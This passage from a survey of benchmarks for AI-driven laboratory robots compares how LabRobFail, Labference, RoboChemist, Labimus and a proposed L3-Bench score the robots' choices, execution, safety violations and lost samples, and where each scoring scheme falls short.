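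GPT-4o graded the open answers on safety by judging whether each plan was workable and safe. It gave its own plans 78 out of 100, but only 33% of them matched what experts would have done. Plans written by people scored 88, and 85% of them matched. Sun and colleagues conclude that the AI judge is too lenient and include both figures in the overall safety score. Using such a judge instead of the word counts that LabRobFail uses to grade corrections would be risky unless people checked a good share of its verdicts.

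A smaller study, *From Sensing to Reasoning*, found a similar limit. It tested whether models could judge if equipment was ready, a task was possible or an instruction was malicious. No model scored above 80% overall once it had to respect laboratory procedures and safety rules. In several scenarios based on real laboratories, open models with only two to three billion parameters matched or outperformed OpenAI's much larger ones.

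### Which models these tests cover

These scores apply to particular models, some of which are already old. The general models in LabRobFail were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models, three of which have 13 billion parameters or fewer. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 on unfamiliar scenes, where the specialized model's lead was smallest. The newest models in LABSHIELD are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4. BEAKER covers the most recent models, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

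None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, one of the stronger models released since, which did best on the robot-arm puzzles that Xie and colleagues built. A newer model may not be better at laboratory work, though. On BEAKER, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.5, up from 40.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5.5 scored 55.4, slightly below GPT-5.4 at 57.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

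Measured accuracy can depend as much on the test as on the model. General models detected failures with 47% to 60% accuracy in LabRobFail. The best general model in FailBench reached 77%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96% on the short recordings that Dong and colleagues used. The specialized model's 91% on familiar scenes is well above the general models' results in LabRobFail but below Gemini's 96%. No one has yet run the specialized model on FailBench or on Dong and colleagues' recordings, or run the latest general models on LabRobFail with larger pictures, so there is no direct evidence that a laboratory would do better with the specialized model than with a current general one.

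## Scoring what the robot chose and did, step by step

Suppose two robots each have to load tube 3 into a centrifuge. The first picks up tube 4 and inserts it perfectly. The second picks up tube 3 but drops it. Both count as failures under a success rate like the one in *LabRobFail*'s supervisor trial, so the rate doesn't show whether a robot needs better judgment or a better grip.

Several evaluations now score each part of a robot's attempt separately. They differ in what they count as a part, and most still leave out the damage a failure causes.

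### Checklists, margins and grades

Kress-Gazit and colleagues set out much of this approach in 2024. They first advise defining success before the trials begin. Three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designs a task write the criteria, and that someone else who doesn't know which policy is running apply them.

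During each attempt, the evaluator fills in a rubric of yes-or-no questions. In one test, two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. The weakest of three policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts. The rubric showed that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time but usually failed to lift the pancake afterwards, so anyone improving the policy would know to work on the lift.

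Descriptions of failures can distinguish policies with similar success rates. Two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. In six of its seven failures, Policy A failed to grasp the bar or dropped it early. Policy B picked it up every time, but in all six of its failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. With a glass sample tube, Policy A's failures could break the tube, while Policy B's could leave it in the wrong rack.

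Kress-Gazit and colleagues measure how close an attempt came to failing using signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about measurements over time. A rule might require a sample to stay below 80 °C throughout a run. Software then calculates the margin, which here is the limit minus the highest temperature reached. Runs that peak at 40 °C and 79 °C both pass, but the first has a margin of 40 degrees and the second has a margin of 1 degree. A run that peaks at 83 °C fails, with a margin of −3 degrees.

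Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used grades instead of a checklist in *Eval-Actions*. They recorded more than 13,000 attempts by real robot arms, controlled by humans or learned policies. Ten experts each graded the same subset of about 6,000 attempts from 1 to 10, based on success, smoothness, speed and visible collisions. The experts ranked the attempts in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.91 between one expert and the rest. The correlation between the grades and plain success or failure was only 0.53.

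Grading how well a robot performs a task can reverse a ranking based on success rate. In 100 trials each, a policy called RDT succeeded 56% of the time and ACT 40%, but RDT's average grade was 2.43 out of 10 and ACT's was 3.70. Even if all of RDT's failed attempts received the minimum grade of 1, its successful ones averaged only about 3.6. These grades are less certain than grades from people because they came from a model trained on experts' grades. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the experts' on familiar tasks and 0.71 when both the task and the robot arm were new.

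A single grade also combines very different faults. A cautious arm that takes a minute and a hasty one that knocks over a bottle might both get a 5. Liu and colleagues caution that their collision marks are evidence about the quality of an attempt, not proof that it was safe.

### Choice, execution and completion

*Labference*, from November 2026, separates a robot's decisions from its movements more thoroughly. It scores the robot's first choice, how well the robot carries out a correct choice, and whether it completes the task. If tube 3 is the correct tube, a robot that inserts tube 4 fails on choice, while one that picks up tube 3 and drops it passes on choice but fails on execution.

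The benchmark's centrifuge task shows why the choice has to depend on what has already happened. A centrifuge spins samples at high speed, so two tubes of equal weight must sit opposite each other to balance it. If the rotor has *n* slots, numbered from 0, the slot opposite slot *j* is

(*j* + *n*/2) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. With twelve slots, slot 7 is opposite slot 1. Now suppose the robot aims the first tube at slot 1 but it settles in slot 2. The second tube now belongs in slot 8. A robot that follows its original plan will put it neatly into slot 7 and leave the rotor unbalanced. If the first tube doesn't go in at all, the robot has to deal with that before it touches the second.

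Progress therefore counts only when a physical event confirms it, even if the robot reports that it has finished the step. The first tube counts as inserted when it is within 10 degrees of the slot's axis, at least 60% of the way in, free of the gripper and stable for half a second.

The evaluator identifies a choice from the robot's movements, such as when its fingers close on a tube or when the tube starts to enter a slot. The first identifiable choice stays on record even if the robot later corrects it. Several choices may be right. In a harder weighing task, for example, a balance holds a 100-gram sample and a 50-gram weight, and the target is 220 grams. The robot has to remove the 50-gram weight and add weights of 100 and 20 grams, in any order.

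A third task tests memory. The robot puts a tube into a rack with twelve holes, someone or something moves the rack while the cameras are covered, and the robot has to retrieve the same tube from others that look identical. If it put the tube in hole B3, the right answer is still B3 after the rack turns 180 degrees, although that hole is now in a different place. If it put the tube in B2 by mistake, the right answer is B2. If the robot smoothly picked up a neighboring tube instead, the laboratory would accurately measure the wrong sample.

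Some robots never reach the later decisions, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose a robot reaches the choice of the second slot in 60 of 100 runs and chooses correctly in 45. It is right in 75% of the decisions it reached but in 45% of all its runs. *Labference* requires both figures, along with the share of runs that reached the decision.

### Changing one fact, or supplying one answer

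A robot can also choose correctly by luck or habit. To detect this, *Labference* uses pairs of scenes that have the same goal and layout but differ in one fact that changes the right choice. For example, the first tube sits in slot 1 in one scene and in slot 2 in the other. The robot gets credit for a pair only if it chooses correctly in both scenes. A robot that always picks slot 7 would be right in half of these scenes but would score zero on the pairs. A robot that guessed between slots 7 and 8 would, on average, be right in half of the scenes and a quarter of the pairs.

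When a robot fails, the evaluator can return to the same starting point and help it with one part of the task:

| Part | Help that the robot receives |
|---|---|
| Recognition | The facts visible in the scene, such as which slot is full |
| Decision | A correct next step, such as "put this tube in slot 8" |
| Location | The exact positions of the possible targets, or of the one it chose |
| Skill | A separate controller that carries out the robot's choice |

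The skill controller carries out any physically possible choice the robot makes, even a wrong one, so that its help does not also correct the robot's decision. The benefit of each kind of help is the average difference in outcome between runs with and without it from the same starting points.

Suppose a robot chooses the right slot 20% of the time and inserts a tube successfully 50% of the time, whichever slot it chose. Without help, it completes 10% of its runs. Giving it the right slot raises this to 50%, while giving it a perfect controller raises it only to 20%, so choosing the slot is the main bottleneck. Giving it both raises completion to 100%, a gain of 90 points, compared with 50 points for the two separate gains added together. An evaluator who replaced only the controller might wrongly conclude that the controller's errors hardly mattered.

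### Results from the weighing task

So far, *Labference* has results only for its easiest weighing task, and only in simulation. An unlabeled sample sits on a balance, and the robot has to reach a target of 160, 180 or 200 grams by adding one of four weights: 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. The reading must be within 1 gram of the target and stay stable for three seconds after the robot lets go. The robot has to let go because the simulated balance responds to force, so a hand pressing on the pan could produce the right reading.

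The researchers trained two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.5, on 180 demonstrations each. They also tested a system in which an OpenAI GPT model controlled the robot using camera images and the robot's state.

| System | Trials | Right weight chosen | Task completed | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 2 min 16 s |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 1 min 27 s |
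| GPT-driven system | 10 | 10 | 8 | About 31 min |

A robot that picked one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time. The two trained policies were right 20% and 18% of the time, so there is no sign that they used the balance's reading. In one trial, the balance showed 170 grams and the target was 180 grams, and π0.5 added the 100-gram weight. GR00T-N1.5 added the 50-gram weight in the same situation. The researchers also noticed that the policies tended to keep choosing the same weight, but the researchers have not counted how often.

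The GPT-driven system succeeded in 80% of trials and π0.5 in 16%, but once they had chosen the right weight, both completed eight of ten trials. Perfect handling would have raised π0.5's success rate only to 20%, whereas perfect choices might have raised it to about 80%. This last estimate is rough because the scenes in which π0.5 chose correctly may also have been easier to handle. *Labference* describes a planned test of execution alone, in which every system is given the same correct choice and starts from the same point.

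The GPT-driven system's two failures seem to have come from gripping a weight at an angle and dropping it. The system chose correctly in all ten trials, but with so few trials, its true rate of correct choices could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. Its trials also used different scenes from the other systems' trials.

The GPT-driven system was also slow, taking about 30 minutes of computation and 50 seconds of movement per trial. The simulator paused while the model computed, but a real reaction would have continued. The researchers do not report what the computation cost. Dividing each system's average time by its success rate gives about 14 minutes per completed weighing for π0.5, 18 for GR00T-N1.5 and nearly 40 for the GPT-driven system. By that measure the GPT-driven system loses its advantage, but the comparison assumes that somebody notices each failure and resets the balance. In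 an unattended laboratory, a wrong weight left on the pan could spoil the next measurement.

The most original parts of *Labference* (the paired scenes, the four kinds of help, the centrifuge and the rack) have no published results yet.

### Progress and precision

Measuring out a powder is much harder than moving a weight. In *Labimus*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulated a humanoid robot measuring out 0.850 grams of powder to within 0.001 grams. (This is not the Wu group that tested remote repairs.) The steps include opening the balance's door, putting a small container on the pan, setting the reading to zero, picking up a spatula and scooping the powder.

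The scoring has three levels. The first two measure whether the robot completed an operation and how precisely it did so. The third is a progress score for the whole procedure, which gives each step a weight. Weighing the powder is worth 0.35, placing the container 0.15, and each of the other five steps 0.10. A robot that completes everything except the weighing scores 0.65, whether it stops with the spatula in its hand or scatters the powder across the balance.

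Three learned policies each made 150 attempts at some of the single operations. They opened the door in 47% to 57% of attempts and closed it in 7% to 41%. The best policy pressed the button that zeroes the balance in only 2% of attempts, and the other two never pressed it.

The only result on precision is for placing the container. ACT got it onto the pan in 8 of 150 attempts, and in 5 of those it was within 15 millimeters of the center. Wu and colleagues present this as a gap between completing a task and doing it precisely enough. The idea is sound, but the only evidence for it here is the three attempts in which the container reached the pan but was more than 15 millimeters from the center.

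The researchers have not yet reported results for weighing the powder or for the full procedure. If a robot zeroes the balance in 2% of attempts, only about 3 of 150 runs will get past that step. An estimate of the full procedure's precision would then depend on a few runs, so they may have to test the weighing separately until the robot gets better at the earlier steps.

*LabDex*, another benchmark from 2026, covers tasks from single skills to complete workflows and includes real-world demonstrations. According to *Labference*, *LabDex* reports both success and how many of the required skills the robot completed. This count shows how far the robot got, but not whether the sample was still usable when it stopped.

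Progress scores are most useful for long procedures. In LabUtopia's seven-step beaker-cleaning task, on average about half of the runs that reached each of the last six steps failed there. A robot that did the first six steps well and nearly always failed at the seventh could have had the same final success rate.

### When a spill scores higher than a missed grasp

In *RoboChemist*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested a real two-armed robot with real chemicals. A vision-language model plans the experiment, marks on a picture where the robot should grip, and checks the result of each step. A vision-language-action policy moves the arms. The researchers ran each task 20 times and reported a success rate and a compliance rate, which is the average of scores between 0 and 1 for following proper procedure.

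| Result of a pour | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| The robot fails to grasp the container | 0 |
| It grasps the container but spills everything | 0.25 |
| It spills a little | 0.75 |
| It pours with control | 1 |

The partial scores show faults that the success rate leaves out. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials of stirring a solution, but its compliance rate was only 0.825. Under the scoring rules, a proper stir earns 1, and an uneven one that hits the container's wall earns 0.5. An average of 0.825 means 7 of the 20 successful trials had this fault.

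But the pouring scale rewards progress even when it does harm. A robot that misses the container leaves everything as it was and can try again, while one that spills all of the acid has lost the sample and made a hazard. Suppose two robots each pour perfectly in two of four trials. If the first misses the container in its other two trials and the second spills everything, the first has a compliance rate of 0.5 and the second 0.625. Similarly, on the scale for pressing a button, pressing so hard that the equipment moves earns 0.5, while pressing too gently to start it earns 0.25.

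A successful retry can also hide harm. When the vision-language model classifies a step as failed, the robot tries again. Retrying raised success at pouring from 80% to 95% and compliance from 0.663 to 0.800. But if a robot spills liquid and then pours properly on its second attempt, the run may count as a success even though the spilled liquid is still on the bench. *Labference* therefore separates clean completions from recovered ones, in which the robot made a mistake and then corrected it.

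Zhang and colleagues also report success at each step of complete experiments. In the longest, the robot dissolves sodium hydroxide, a strong base, adds an indicator that turns the solution pink, and then pours in hydrochloric acid until the color disappears. All 20 trials got through the first step, 19 through the second, 18 through the third, 16 through the fourth and 8 through the last. Eight of the 12 failures therefore occurred at the last step. The policy π0, working without the planner and checker, completed the experiment once in 20 trials.

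The last step also shows the limits of judging success by appearance. The solution loses its color at about the point where the acid has neutralized the base, but it stays colorless if the robot keeps pouring. On camera, a correct result would look the same as one with far too much acid, and the robot can't take the acid back out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is not suited to tasks that need strict control of quantities. A balance under the beaker or a pH meter in it would detect the excess acid, an error that neither the success rate nor the compliance rate includes.

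### A benchmark that counts violations and repairs

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes L3-Bench, a test that would rely on such measurements. It covers diluting liquids, adding a reagent in response to readings such as pH, and recovering from deliberate faults such as slips and communication timeouts. So far it is only a design, with no results.

It scores a complete attempt by its physical result, its safety violations and its cost. The cost is

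*C* = *t* + η₁*R* + η₂*H*,

where *t* is the time taken, *R* is the number of retries and *H* is the number of human interventions. The constants η₁ and η₂ convert each retry and intervention into extra time, and researchers must fix them before the test. Suppose a run takes 40 minutes with two retries and one intervention, and the constants are 2 and 15 minutes. Its cost is 40 + 4 + 15, or 59 minutes. A robot that took 50 minutes without help would score better.

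The main safety measure is the share of operations with at least one violation of a limit, such as a maximum temperature. In this measure, a sample that is one degree too hot for a second counts the same as a runaway reaction. The design therefore also measures how long violations last, and its safety software calculates margins like those that Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend. To compare different hazards, the software divides each margin by a fixed scale and takes the smallest result. For example, if the temperature is 6 degrees below its limit on a scale of 10, and the gripping force is 1 newton below its limit on a scale of 5, the scaled margins are 0.6 and 0.2, so the force is the more urgent concern.

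Each failed attempt gets a main label for the first event that prevented it from finishing normally. The labels distinguish a wrong decision by the AI model from a broken device and from a stop ordered by the safety software. That way, a robot would not look unreliable just because its safety software had worked.

The wider framework also requires laboratories to mark operations that they cannot undo. The control software can then request a higher level of approval or forbid automatic retries. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend that laboratories classify operations in advance.

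### Which scores record harm and lost samples

The evaluations that score a robot's parts or steps differ in how much they record about the consequences of a failure.

| Evaluation | Harm | Lost samples | Whether a failure could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kress-Gazit and colleagues | Collisions, yes or no | Only if the rubric asks | Only if the rubric asks |
| Liu and colleagues | Collisions and drops lower the grade | No separate record | No |
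| Wu and colleagues, *Labimus* | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Some spills and rough handling lower the score | Spills, by rough amount | No |
| *Labference* | Safety violations | No separate record | An irreversible violation cancels completion |
| *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* | Safety violations and their duration | Only through the final yield | Marks operations in advance |

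*Labference* has the strictest rule. If a robot commits an irreversible violation, the attempt does not count as complete, even if the robot later puts everything back. But the published weighing trials provide little evidence of how well this rule works, because a robot can undo a mistake by lifting the wrong weight off the pan. A test with a limited sample, such as a powder that the robot can spill only once, would be more informative.

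None of these evaluations reports the chance that a robot can retry after a failed step, which strongly affected the earlier calculation of how often a 20-step run succeeds. Evaluators could measure this chance by adding a rubric question about whether the next attempt could use the same sample. The answer would be yes if the gripper missed the tube and no if the tube fell and broke. Evaluators already watch or record every attempt, so this would add little work.
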